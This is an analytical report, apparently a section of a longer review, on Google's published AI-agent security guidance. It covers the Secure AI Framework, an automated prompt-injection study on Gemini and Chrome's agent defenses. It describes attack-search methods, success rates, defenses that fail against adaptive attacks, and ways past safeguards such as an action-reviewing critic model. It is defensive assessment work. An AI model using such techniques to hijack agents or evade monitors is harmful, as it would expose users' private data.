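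A buyer can use the paper to find out what a competent supplier should have considered, but it is less useful for deciding which protections to skip. The reviewer mocks as obvious the principle that agent powers must have limitations, then notes that nobody seems to have said the same about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and that MCP has various authentication problems. A buyer can skip a protection only after learning that the supplier already provides it. If a company turns off its own email filter because Google recommends guard models, it is relying on a defense that its agent may not have.

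The reviewer has a similar problem and wants the paper to be clearer about "who has to do what". Most of the passage on testing seems to be about work for Google's customers, but it ends with Google's own reward program. The reviewer also objects to the word "alignment", which the paper uses to mean agreement with the user's intent. If the travel company Expedia uses Gemini to sell someone a ticket, the interests of Expedia, Google and the traveler may differ, and the paper does not settle whose interests the agent should serve.

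Díaz and colleagues call their paper an introduction and promise a "forthcoming, comprehensive whitepaper" with more on the technology and the defenses. Google does not appear to have published it. In November 2026, the *Focus on Agents* page still referred readers to a "detailed white paper on agent security" for a fuller discussion, apparently meaning the 2025 introduction. The closest later document is *Three Layers of Agent Security*, a framework for policymakers. Shah and Flynn (2026) announced it in *Securing the future of AI agents* but did not present it as the promised whitepaper.

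Google has kept publishing advice for builders in the meantime. *Google sets out 20-question framework for AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on another set of questions, for companies that build and deploy agents. The following month, Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* covered an open-source customer support agent that Google had built as a demonstration. Google put the agent's safeguards outside the model in case an attacker has already taken over the model. The demonstration shows that Google's engineers can build an agent along the lines of the 2025 paper, but a customer can't infer from it that the agents Google sells work the same way.

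### The Secure AI Framework

The Secure AI Framework covers much more than agents, and much of it concerns how an organization runs its security. Google lists six core elements:

1. Expand existing security foundations to AI systems.
2. Extend the detection of attacks, and the response to them, to cover AI.
3. Automate defenses to keep pace with new threats.
4. Use consistent controls across the organization's platforms.
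5. Adapt the controls through fast feedback.
6. Consider the risks of an AI system within the business process around it.

The fifth element of the Secure AI Framework is the most specific to AI. SecurityWeek explains that it includes continuous testing, retraining in response to incidents and user feedback, and keeping up with new kinds of prompt injection. Google does not intend the elements to be followed in order. It suggests that an organization first define the business problem, put together a team from several departments and teach everyone the basics of AI.

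The six elements of the Secure AI Framework are duties for managers, so an organization can follow all of them and still release a badly protected agent. Readers have to use the framework's risk map to find anything about a particular kind of system.

The map divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and places 15 risks within that system. Google's *Risks* page describes each risk and lists the controls that reduce it and who can apply them. That can be a "model creator", who trains or develops models, a "model consumer", who uses them to build products, or both. The page assigns four risks, including the poisoning of training data, to creators alone, five to consumers alone, and six to both.

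Two entries in the map matter most to the builder of an email assistant. Google recommends countering prompt injection by checking inputs and outputs and by training and testing the model with attacks, and it assigns this work to both creators and consumers. It recommends countering rogue actions with limited permissions, user approval and checks on outputs, and it assigns all of these to the consumer. This division is sensible, since only the maker of the product decides which tools the agent gets. When Google builds an agent on Gemini, it is both creator and consumer, so it can apply every control on the map. The map doesn't show which ones it has applied.

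Google illustrates most entries in its risk catalogue with real incidents, including Samsung's ban on ChatGPT after a leak of Samsung's source code, the leak of Meta's Llama model and an attack on OpenAI's GPT-4V with text hidden in images. Only one involves a Google product. In that attack, malicious add-ons eavesdropped on people near Amazon Alexa and Google Home speakers. The catalogue covers risks for the whole industry, so it need not focus on Google, but customers will not learn from it how Google's own agents have failed.

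Organizations can also assess themselves with Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, which has 13 questions on topics such as access controls, attack testing, and whether the organization builds or deploys agents. It then produces a report that lists which risks are relevant and which the organization has mitigated.

A second tool, Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, deals with agents alone. It asks whether the agent

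- has its own identity and narrow permissions,
- keeps a record of its actions,
- lets users oversee important ones,
- runs on a model with built-in protection against injection,
- has policy guardrails on its tools,
- screens its inputs and outputs,
- and has been through tests with prompt injection attacks.

Each answer counts as either a mitigation in place or one that needs consideration. For six of the questions, the report explains why the mitigation helps, but for the seventh, on testing, it repeats the question instead.

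If Google published its own answers for one of its agents, a customer would learn a fair amount about which defenses are active, but not how well they work. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could truthfully answer "yes" to the question about testing, even though one in three of its data-fetching attacks got past the model. The maker of an agent that resisted every attack would give the same answer. Google neither collects nor shares the answers, so the tool produces no public record for any agent.

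### What version 2.0 added for agents

Version 2.0 of the framework, from October 2025, incorporated the ideas of the May paper. The older map already included rogue actions and listed permissions and user approval as controls. The new version adds observability as a third control and a separate map for agents, which follows almost the same stages as the paper. Google assigns all three controls to model consumers.

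The descriptions of the risks are also more up to date. Google now warns that an attacker can hijack the communication between two agents even if each is secure against direct attacks. An attack may also lie dormant. In Google's example, a rule hidden in a calendar invitation makes the agent open the user's front door when the user later says an unrelated word. By then the user has forgotten the invitation, and the action seems to have no cause. In another example, what an agent should disclose depends on context. An agent booking a restaurant should not reveal the user's health history, even though it has permission to read it.

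The framework and the paper don't quite agree on user approval. The framework calls for approval of *any* action that alters user data or that the agent takes on the user's behalf. Díaz and colleagues require confirmation only for critical or irreversible actions, and their spending rule would apparently allow a $60 purchase without confirmation. Perhaps setting a spending limit counts as approving smaller purchases in advance, which would reconcile the two. Otherwise they describe different products, and the one that follows the framework would ask before adding every calendar entry. Someone who knows only that an agent "follows Google's principles" can't predict whether it will ask before sending an email.

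Kotsovinos and Flynn presented three things in support of the new version: the agent risk map, the donation of the map's data to the Coalition for Secure AI, and "security capabilities rolling out across Google agents", which were meant to make the agents secure by design and ensure they apply the three principles. The coalition is an industry group whose founding members include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

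This last item matters most to a customer because it concerns Google's own products, but it is only one sentence long. Kotsovinos and Flynn do not name the agents or the capabilities, and "rolling out" suggests that some agents did not yet have them in October 2025. A customer who bought a Google agent that month could not have known whether it had the capabilities.

### Advice and claims about deployment

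Díaz and colleagues also write that Google is "advocating for and implementing" its two-layer approach and that it "employs" defense in depth. Although they call the paper an "aspirational framework" in its abstract, some of it evidently describes work that Google has done. The three principles, however, are proposals for what developers "should adopt", and the $500 limit is something a policy "might" contain, so there is no reason to expect that limit in a Google product.

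Google describes the Secure AI Framework as an "externalization" of the internal framework it uses to secure its own AI, which is some reason to think it follows its own advice. But each product team must still decide how to apply an internal framework, and a system card records those decisions.

*Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, a guide by Curry and Beanish, most clearly separates Google's work from the customer's. For every control in the framework, it lists what Google does and what the customer should consider. This largely addresses the complaint on Shostack + Friends Blog about who has to do what, at least for companies that build agents on Google's Vertex AI platform.

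Curry and Beanish write that an application's developer has the main responsibility for getting users' consent. The platform records administrative activity by default, but customers have to enable detailed logging of an agent's steps. So an agent can run on Google's infrastructure and model without asking for confirmation or keeping a full record. For transparency toward users, Curry and Beanish list model cards, technical reports and terms of service as the documents Google contributes. They exclude Google's consumer Gemini apps and Gemini Enterprise from the guide, which leaves out many of the agents that people would want to look up.

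| Statement about Google's practice | Where it applies | What a customer still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Google is implementing the two-layer approach (Díaz and colleagues) | Google's agents, unnamed | Which agents have which layers |
| Google offers controls that follow the paper's guidelines (Chuvakin) | Agentspace, a Google Cloud product for workplace agents | Which controls are on by default, and how well they work |
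| Security capabilities are rolling out (Kotsovinos and Flynn) | Google's agents, unnamed | Which capabilities, in which agents, by when |
| Google provides built-in protections for each control (Curry and Beanish) | Agents that customers build on Vertex AI | What the builder of a given agent has added |

Chuvakin's statement is the only one in the table about a named, finished product, and it is a single sentence mentioning login controls, model safeguards, security assessments, logging and detection. Even so, it shows how little Google would have to add to the 2025 paper. A list of Google's agents, with the defenses active in each, would make much of the paper usable as product documentation, because it already explains what the defenses are and where they fail.

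OpenAI publishes both general advice and system cards. *Agent security in the enterprise*, its guide for security leaders who are introducing agents, lists Google's Secure AI Framework among its sources, so OpenAI evidently finds the framework useful as guidance.

These documents answer only the second of the seven checklist questions, on risks. They cover the risks of agents in general, with little on misuse by the user. On the third question, they explain the kinds of defense Google favors but do not identify which are active in a given agent. They do not answer the other five questions for any Google agent, which cover the product's version, test performance, outside findings, remaining risk and updates.

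## What Google measured in its study of prompt injection against Gemini

Google's study of prompt injection reports test results, which its other two security papers do not. Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini with automated tools, tried several defenses that other researchers had proposed, and measured how well the next generation of the model resisted attacks after special training. Some of the published results were good, and others were very bad. One attack still succeeded in 94.6% of test cases against Gemini 2.5, part of what Google called its most secure model family.

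### How the test works

Shi and colleagues ran the test on synthetic conversations with an email assistant like the one described earlier. In each conversation, the user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and then asks for a summary of the latest email, which contains the attacker's text. Using synthetic conversations puts no real user's data at risk, and because the researchers know what the private information is, software can check every function call for it.

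In another scenario, the agent works with a calendar instead of email. Strangers can reach a calendar about as easily as an inbox, since anyone who knows a person's email address can usually send an invitation.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the attacker's ignorance of the conversation makes the task harder than getting a model to misbehave in some general way. The researchers therefore construct an injection first and then try it on a varied set of conversations. In the notation used earlier, with *n* conversations that each have their own request *uᵢ* and private data *dᵢ*, the attack success rate of an injection *a* is

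ASR(*a*) = (number of conversations in which *M*(*uᵢ*, *dᵢ*, *a*) contains *f*(*dᵢ*)) ÷ *n*

The rate estimates what share of recipients would lose data if an attacker sent the same email to thousands of people. This assumes that every recipient uses an agent like the one tested and has private information in the conversation.

The rates that Shi and colleagues give for individual attacks are multiples of 0.2%, which fits a test set of 500 conversations. With that many, chance in the choice of conversations would shift a result by about four percentage points at most, which is too small to explain the large differences in the study. The search for injections adds more uncertainty, because a second or longer search might find a text that works better.

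The study also counts an attack as successful only if the agent makes a function call that sends out private data. It would not count an injection that made the agent delete files, leaked data through an image link, or altered a summary to mislead the user. Of the two kinds of harm that Díaz and colleagues describe, the study covers sensitive data disclosure fairly well and rogue actions hardly at all.

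In Google's test, the private data is also already in the conversation, so the test is less informative about data that an agent would have to fetch first, which is the case where ChatGPT agent did worse.

### Four ways to search for an injection

People can write injections by hand, but Google DeepMind found this too slow when its models were changing so quickly. It built a system for automated red teaming that attacks Gemini continuously. Shi and colleagues describe four methods, each of which searches for a text that works well:

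- **Actor Critic** has one model propose injections and revise them according to the target model's estimate of how likely each is to succeed.
- **Beam Search** starts from a plain request for the data, adds random pieces of text to the end, and keeps the additions that make success more likely.
- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** has a model write several injections, tests them on the target, drops the failures and develops the promising ones further.
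- **Linear Generation** also has a model write the injections, but in a simple sequence without TAP's branches.

The first two methods use probability scores from the target model, which someone attacking a finished product usually can't see. TAP needs only the model's responses and, as SecurityWeek notes, no knowledge of how the model works, so its results are probably the closest guide to what a patient outsider could do.

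Google gives the attacker information that real attackers lack, which could be seen as unfair to its own model. It defends the choice by arguing that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. This seems right, because if a strong attack fails, weaker ones of the same kind will probably fail too, whereas a weak attack can fail even against a vulnerable system. Real attackers may also get the information later, for example by stealing a model or finding a similar one whose probabilities are public.

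When Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 without added defenses, at least one attack in every setting succeeded in more than 70% of cases. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the success rate of the best attack in each setting is a better measure of the danger than the average across all attacks.

### Defenses that fail when the attacker adapts

Shi and colleagues then added defenses to Gemini 2.0 without retraining it. Some came from other researchers and some from Google DeepMind's own staff. The team sorted them into changes to the prompt and checks on inputs or outputs.

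| Defense | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Change to the prompt | Shows the model examples of injections and the right way to respond |
| Spotlighting | Change to the prompt | Marks the fetched material so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request |
| Paraphrasing | Change to the prompt | Rewrites the fetched material, which can break an attack that depends on exact wording |
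| Classifier | Check | Uses a separate model to look for injections |
| Self-reflection | Check | Asks the model to review whether it has followed a planted instruction |
| Perplexity filter | Check | Blocks text that a language model finds very improbable, such as a string of random characters |

There are two ways to test such a defense. In a static test, the researchers take injections that worked on the undefended model and retry them with the defense on. In an adaptive test, they search for new injections while the defense is on.

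The perplexity filter should do well against a saved collection of Beam Search attacks, because Beam Search adds random pieces of text to its injections and the filter is designed to detect such text. But an attacker who notices that these messages no longer work can switch to TAP, which produces ordinary sentences that the filter would miss.

Attackers can adapt to a product even when its maker keeps the defenses secret. Anyone can open an account with a public email assistant, fill it with invented data and test hundreds of messages on it before sending one to a stranger.

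Adaptive attacks matched or beat static ones in 16 of 24 comparisons in the study. Google DeepMind singles out spotlighting and self-reflection as defenses that worked against static attacks but were much less effective against adaptive ones. It concludes that a defense tested only on static attacks provides "a false sense of security".

The other eight comparisons are interesting as well. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the old static text, so a perfect adaptive search would never do worse than a static attack. If *D* is the defended system and *a*₀ is the injection that worked best on the undefended model, then

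maxₐ ASR(*a*; *D*) ≥ ASR(*a*₀; *D*)

Whenever the adaptive attacks had a lower success rate than the non-adaptive ones, by more than chance would explain, the search must have missed a text that the researchers already had. Shi and colleagues' adaptive results are therefore best read as minimums. A better search, or a person with a new idea, could succeed more often than the automated attacks did.

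The same distinction applies to OpenAI's figures. The 31 scenarios in the Operator card had worked on earlier versions of the model, so the final success rate of 23% is closer to a static result than an adaptive one. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent doesn't describe how the company produced its attacks in enough detail to tell which kind they were. The gap between Google's 53.6% for one attack and OpenAI's 33% for data the agent had to fetch could easily come from how hard the attackers tried, so it doesn't show customers that Google's model was weaker.

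### Training Gemini 2.5 to ignore injections

For Gemini 2.5, Google changed the model itself through adversarial training. It used the automated attacks to generate effective injections for many realistic scenarios involving sensitive information, then trained the model to ignore the planted instructions and carry out the user's original request.

It matters that the correct response was not a refusal, because a model that refused to summarize any inbox containing a suspicious message would keep its data safe but let anyone disable the assistant by sending an email. Google DeepMind writes that the training did not significantly affect the model's performance on normal tasks, which was the other risk of a defense like this.

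| Attack | Earlier success rate | Success rate on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Static attacks | 92% | 18% |
| TAP, email scenario | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Most successful adaptive attack, calendar scenario | 100% | 94.6% |
| The same calendar attack, with a warning added to the prompt | – | 6.2% |

In the first row, Gemini 2.5 resisted four attacks out of five, a large improvement over Gemini 2.0. This probably gives real protection against attackers who copy an old injection from the internet, but the model did much worse against an attacker who searched for a new one. The training had almost no effect on the strongest calendar attack.

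SecurityWeek used the email result to illustrate the study and argued that cybersecurity can realistically aim to make attacks harder and more expensive. Google DeepMind describes its goal similarly. The goal is sensible, but halving the success rate may not do much to achieve it. An attacker who emails 10,000 users of an agent like the one tested would get data from about 5,400 of them instead of nearly all, and could make up the difference by sending more emails, which costs almost nothing. Training that forced the attacker to spend weeks looking for an injection would be a better deterrent, but a success rate doesn't measure how long the search took.

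The warning had a much larger effect. It consists of a few sentences that a developer can add to the prompt to tell the model that fetched material may contain hostile instructions. With the warning, the calendar attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. This result covers one attack in one scenario, and the lesson about static tests applies to warnings too, so 6.2% should not be taken as the risk in a real calendar assistant. But it shows that a few sentences in a product's prompt can matter more than the choice of model, so a customer would need to know whether the prompt included them.

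The result is also a reason not to dismiss simple defenses, even though they lack the guarantees Willison wants. The warning takes the developer almost no effort to add and, at least in this case, it was more effective than the training alone.

### The 47% average

Shi and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell by an average of 47% between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. The 47% is the average of the drops in six comparisons, which were 46.2, 25.4, 70.6, 5.4, 37.2 and 98.6 percentage points.

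So the 47% is a fall in percentage points. Most readers would probably take "a 47% reduction" to mean that 47% of the attacks that used to succeed now fail, which is a relative reduction. If an attack's success rate falls from 80% to 40%, for example, it falls by 40 percentage points, but the relative reduction is 50%. The average relative reduction across the six comparisons is about 54%. Google reported the smaller number, so the loose wording doesn't look like an attempt to exaggerate.

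The bigger problem is that the average combines very different results. The largest fall was 98.6 points, so that attack must have gone from working almost every time to working in at most 1.4% of cases. The smallest was 5.4 points, for the calendar attack. The average of the five smaller falls is 37 points. Neither average describes what an attacker would face, because an attacker with one method that works 1% of the time and another that works 95% of the time will choose the second.

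It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the special training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. A more capable model might be better at noticing that an instruction in an email makes no sense, or it might follow the instruction more competently. To isolate the effect of the training, one would have to compare two versions of Gemini 2.5 that differed only in that training.

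A related difficulty is that Google used automated attacks both to make the training examples and to test the result. The test is still fair in one important respect, because the adaptive attacks searched for new injections that worked on the trained model. But a model may learn to recognize the style of text these methods produce. An injection from a person who writes differently, or from a method not used in training, could succeed more often than the test suggests. Google DeepMind accepts that determined attackers might find new weaknesses and that no model is completely immune. Google has since written, in a post about its Workspace office software, that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from.

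### A candid study of a model

In some ways the study is more candid than OpenAI's system cards. Shi and colleagues explain how each of their attack methods works, whereas OpenAI doesn't say how many cases its injection results for ChatGPT agent cover or how it searched for attacks. They report which defenses failed, including some that other companies might be using. They also publish a success rate of 94.6% against a model that Google was selling at the time. A company that wanted only to reassure its customers would have reported just the static attacks, whose success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

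Google may have found it easier to be candid because the study doesn't concern a product. The paper reports a 94.6% attack success rate against a model in a laboratory. If the same figure appeared in a system card for a calendar assistant, Google would have to explain why it was releasing the assistant anyway. OpenAI had to publish its figures for ChatGPT agent alongside the launch, and it didn't fully explain why it was releasing the agent despite them.

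The study's most important omission for a customer is the software around the model. Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini without the deployed product's safeguards. Google lists five that it has built into Gemini, including classifiers and user confirmation. Some of these might have stopped the calendar attack, but the study didn't measure how often they would have.

Shi and colleagues also tested the Flash versions of Gemini. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family, introduces Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and describes Pro as the most capable model Google had made. Results for Flash may not hold for Pro, which might be better at spotting an attack or at carrying it out. The claim that the whole family was Google's most secure needs evidence for each model. The published results also omit some scenarios, so readers can't tell whether the calendar was an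 exception or other tools had the same weakness.

The checklist shows how much of the study is about the model. The scores below rate the study alone, from the point of view of a reader who wants to judge a Google agent.

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Product and version | No | Names generations of Gemini but no agent built on them |
| 2. Risks | Partly | Covers the theft of data through indirect prompt injection in depth, and no other risk |
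| 3. Active defenses | Partly | Describes the training given to Gemini 2.5, but not which other defenses any product uses |
| 4. Performance | Partly | Detailed results from strong attacks, on the model alone |
| 5. Outside testing | No | Google's own researchers carried out the attacks |
| 6. Remaining risk | Partly | Reports how often attacks still work, without a decision to release anything |
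| 7. Updates | No | Covers models that Google has since replaced |

The ChatGPT agent card also has "Partly" for performance, but for a different reason. OpenAI's injection results are less informative about the model because a reader can't tell how strong the attacks were. However, they are for a named product, and the card lists several of the settings that surrounded the model at launch. Google's study gives much more information about the attacks, but its results aren't tied to a product.

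This study and the security paper would both be more useful with a list of Google's agents and the defenses active in each. If the list also showed which agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study would provide much of the information expected from a system card for each of those agents.

### Injection results for later models

None of these figures show how current Gemini models behave. They describe models from the spring of 2025, and Google has released Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 since the study.

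Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for each of Google's models with the date it was published or last updated, which was October 13, 2026, for Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says the company may update a card when it improves a model or has new evaluations. This is better practice than OpenAI's, which did not update its ChatGPT agent card even when the product disappeared.

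The longest of these documents deal mostly with dangers other than prompt injection. In its frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google assesses whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes a first look at misalignment. Prompt injection is not one of these areas. Google built the framework behind the report around capabilities that could lead to severe harm, and an email that steals one person's passport number is far below that level. But a customer deciding whether to connect a mailbox is more likely to suffer that kind of theft than the severe harms Google assessed.

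Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Its section on adversarial robustness covers jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological harm. A model could be very good at refusing these requests and still forward an innocent user's email to a stranger.

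More recent figures on attacks against agents are available from outside Google. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark by a security company that takes professional tasks, such as analyzing a portfolio of bonds and recommending a trading strategy, and plants attacks in them. The attacks aim at data theft, ransomware and unauthorized changes to systems, so they include the rogue actions that Google's 2025 test mostly left out. In November 2026 the benchmark had results for 22 models, including these:

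| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | ±5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |

These are good results for Google, whose two Gemini 4 models have the lowest attack success rates on the list. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it would have little reason to make a model look safer than it is. The order of the top models is uncertain, though. All the percentages on the list fit a total of 210 runs per model, which would mean that five attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, nine against Gemini 4 Argon and 47 against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The difference between the two Gemini 4 models could easily be chance, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.6 Flash is too large for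 that.

The 2.4% figure and the 94.6% from 2025 are not directly comparable, because the two tests use different tasks and attacks and count different harms. The drop therefore doesn't show that Google had almost solved the problem. PromptArmor argues that existing benchmarks rely on simplified situations. That is a fair criticism of Google's test, which uses a single request and a single planted message. PromptArmor's tasks are longer and closer to what companies use agents for. However, it bases its attacks on methods its staff have found in the real world, and appears to run the same collection against every model instead of searching for the best attack on each.

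That would make the benchmark closer to a static test. In 2025, static attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 18% of the time, while an adaptive attack in the calendar scenario succeeded more than five times as often. Gemini 4 may also be far more robust than its predecessors against adaptive attacks, but only a test that searches for new injections against Gemini 4 could show that.

Attacks succeeded about nine times as often on Gemini 3.6 Flash as on Gemini 4 Carbon. A company considering a Google agent can't apply either figure until it knows which of these models the agent runs on, and whether Google might move it to a cheaper one after the contract is signed.

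## What Google has published on the defenses of named products

Google's blog posts about the Gemini app, the Workspace office programs and the Chrome browser are its closest equivalent to product documentation. Unlike the security papers, they link specific defenses to specific products, which partly answers the checklist's third question, on active defenses. None of the posts includes attack success rates for the finished product.

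### Five defenses around Gemini

Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* on June 13, 2025, less than a month after the Gemini study. It covers the Gemini app and the Gemini features in Workspace, which can read a user's mail and files, and describes five defenses around the model.

| Defense | What it does | What a user still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
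| Content classifiers | Look for planted instructions in emails and files, and remove the affected items | How many attacks they miss |
| Security reminders | Tell the model, next to the fetched material, to stick to the user's request | The wording |
| Link and image sanitizing | Keeps outside images from loading and removes suspicious links | How many harmful links get through |
| User confirmation | Asks the user before certain risky actions | Which actions |
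| Notices | Tell the user that Gemini has blocked something | How often Gemini blocks harmless material |

Suppose a user asks Gemini to summarize ten emails, and one contains a planted instruction. The classifiers should detect that email and leave it out of the summary. If they miss it, Gemini reads the instruction together with a reminder to ignore it. If Gemini obeys anyway and writes private data into an image link, the application doesn't load the image. If Gemini instead tries to delete an event from the user's calendar, the user may see a confirmation prompt that lets them refuse.

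The statement about images is the most specific of the five. It implies that the image-link attack in Díaz and colleagues' paper should not work on Gemini, which outside researchers can test. The protection against bad links is harder to judge because it relies on Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous websites, which may not recognize an address that an attacker has just registered.

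The reminders described in the June post resemble the warning that worked so well against the 94.6% calendar attack in Google's laboratory study, so the post largely confirms that Gemini uses such a warning in practice. But Google doesn't publish the wording, so outsiders can't assume that the reminders work as well.

Google writes in its post only that risky operations "may" trigger a confirmation prompt, and its one example is deleting calendar events. The Secure AI Framework and the agent security paper differ on when an agent should ask for confirmation, and Google doesn't say in the post which rule Gemini follows. A user therefore can't predict whether Gemini will ask before creating an event or turning on a light.

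Google was still "in the process of rolling out" the classifiers in June 2025, so presumably only some users had them. The post includes no date for completing the rollout. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent at least describes the settings that applied on launch day.

Filtering can also leave a summary incomplete if the classifier removes a harmless email. Google's help page for Workspace administrators lists the notices that users see, such as "Some content was excluded for security reasons", so users at least know to check the inbox. OpenAI published a false alarm count for Operator's monitor, but Google's post doesn't include an equivalent figure.

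The post's only performance figure is that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure is for Gmail's ordinary filters, which existed before Gemini, and doesn't measure how often Gemini follows a planted instruction.

### How Google keeps the Workspace defenses up to date

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google handles new attacks. Google learns of them from its own testers, its automated attacks, outside researchers in the reward program, and public sources such as social media. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether they have seen it before, classify it by technique and harm, and assign it to a team. This process produces a central catalogue of vulnerabilities.

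Google then uses a tool called Simula to generate variants of the attacks in the catalogue. It retrains the classifiers on some of these synthetic examples and keeps others back for testing. It also uses the examples to revise its language models' instructions and to train Gemini. Testing on the held-back examples shows whether a classifier has learned more than the exact texts it saw in training. It is weaker evidence of how well the classifier would detect new kinds of attack, because the training and test examples are both based on attacks Google already knew.

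Retraining takes time, so Google can also respond to an urgent attack by changing a rule in a central policy engine. The engine controls user confirmations, how links are treated, and how Gemini may combine tools. A customer can therefore confirm that a named Google product has the policy engine that Díaz and colleagues recommend. But Google keeps the rules private, so a customer can't find out whether Gemini may send mail outside the company after reading a message from a stranger.

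Some of the quick fixes block a particular pattern of text. They should stop people who copy a known attack, but an attacker can often get around them by rewording the message.

Gavish writes in the post that Google simulates attacks against many Workspace features, including Gmail and Docs, and runs each simulation with and without a given defense. These simulations test the whole product. Neither Google's laboratory study nor OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent reports results from such tests for prompt injection.

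Whole-product tests matter because nobody can work out the combined effect of several defenses from their separate results. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of attacks and users wrongly approve 20% of the harmful actions they are asked about. If the two failures are independent, 2% of attacks succeed. If the attacks that get past the classifier are also the ones that look most innocent to users, up to 10% could succeed. A customer would want to know which figure is closer to the truth, and Google's simulations could show it.

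Google doesn't publish the results. Gavish reports that training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but doesn't give the rate before or after. The only percentage in the post is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, which measures how much test material Google can produce. Google may have a good reason to withhold a breakdown by defense, since attackers could use it to find the weakest layer, but an overall attack success rate for Gmail would help them much less.

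### Permissions in Workspace Studio

*Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, August 2026), a Google post, has more detail about permissions. Workspace Studio is a tool for building automated workflows, called flows. The post explains that a flow gets its own login with only the access its tasks require, rather than all of its owner's permissions. A flow that sends email through Gmail, for example, can't open the owner's files in Drive.

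This limits the damage after an attack has succeeded, however cleverly the attacker phrased the instruction. It does less to protect the mailbox. According to Quinney, a hijacked email flow could still access the user's Gmail messages and take Gmail actions, which might be enough for a thief.

The next protection is the approval setting, which lets administrators require a flow's owner to approve any message to an outside recipient. Administrators can also block Gemini from using certain files, such as those labeled "Financial", and pause every flow in the company at once. The audit logs record which flow took an action and under whose authority. A company could use these details directly in a security review, though it would have to check its own approval settings.

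Quinney gives no test results. One of Studio's defenses is a "self-reflection" check that looks for flows drifting from their task and stops them. Shi and colleagues found that a defense of the same name became much less effective once attackers adapted to it. Studio's version may be better, since it tracks the prompt, the context and the output together and works alongside other classifiers, but customers can't tell without test results.

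### Chrome's browsing agent

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) is Google's most detailed account of a single agent's design. It describes the defenses for a feature that lets Gemini browse websites, click and type for the user. Chrome's agent works in the user's own browser, whereas ChatGPT agent used one on a remote computer. The user may already be logged in to their bank and email, so a hijacked agent could do a lot of damage quickly.

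Parker writes that the Chrome team built on Google's agent security principles, and the design clearly reflects all three. The user has to approve important steps, the software limits where the agent can go, and a work log shows what the agent is doing.

**A second model checks each action.** One Gemini model, the planner, reads web pages and plans what to do. Chrome uses spotlighting to mark web content for the planner, and Google has trained it on known attacks, but Parker accepts that the planner remains vulnerable. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore reviews every action before Chrome carries it out. If an action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and the planner tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

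The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, not the raw page, so instructions on a website can't reach it directly. Suppose the user wants a white T-shirt, and a fake customer review contains an instruction to open the user's bank account. The planner may follow that instruction, but the critic should detect that visiting the bank is unrelated to buying a T-shirt.

A subtler attack would be harder to catch. If the fake review leads the planner to choose a dishonest seller's T-shirt, the proposed action is still to put a white T-shirt in the cart, so the critic is unlikely to reject it. Because the planner has read the page, an attacker might also influence the critic through the planner's choices. Parker's claim covers only poisoning "directly from the web".

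**Chrome limits which sites its agent can use.** Browsers separate websites so that a page from one can't read the user's data on another. An agent that moves between sites for the user could undo this separation. For each task, Chrome therefore keeps two lists of sites, called Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read sites on one list, and may read, click and type on sites on the other.

If someone asks Chrome's agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the agent could be limited to reading the recipe site but allowed to click and type on the grocery site. A gating function that doesn't see untrusted web content decides whether a new site is relevant to the task. Chrome can withhold content from unrelated sites from the model, including third-party ads embedded in the page. Another check limits the model to generating known public web addresses, which makes it harder to leak data inside an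 address.

These limits protect the user's mailbox while the agent is shopping, but less so when the task involves the mailbox, because the mail site then has to be on the list.

Parker writes that Google initially implemented a simpler version of the design in Chrome, which tracks only the sites where the agent may click and type. The post doesn't explain whether the agent could then read any site or only those on that list, which matters a great deal for private data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google was already enforcing both lists and left out the simpler version, so anyone relying on its coverage would have overestimated the protection.

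**The user approves sensitive steps.** Chrome's agent asks before it visits certain sites, such as those for banking or medical records, which Chrome checks against a fixed list. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't see directly. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, it "will try to" pause and get permission or ask the user to finish the step. It can only try, because Chrome must first recognize that a click is about to buy something. OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation when it should, but Parker gives no such figure for Chrome.

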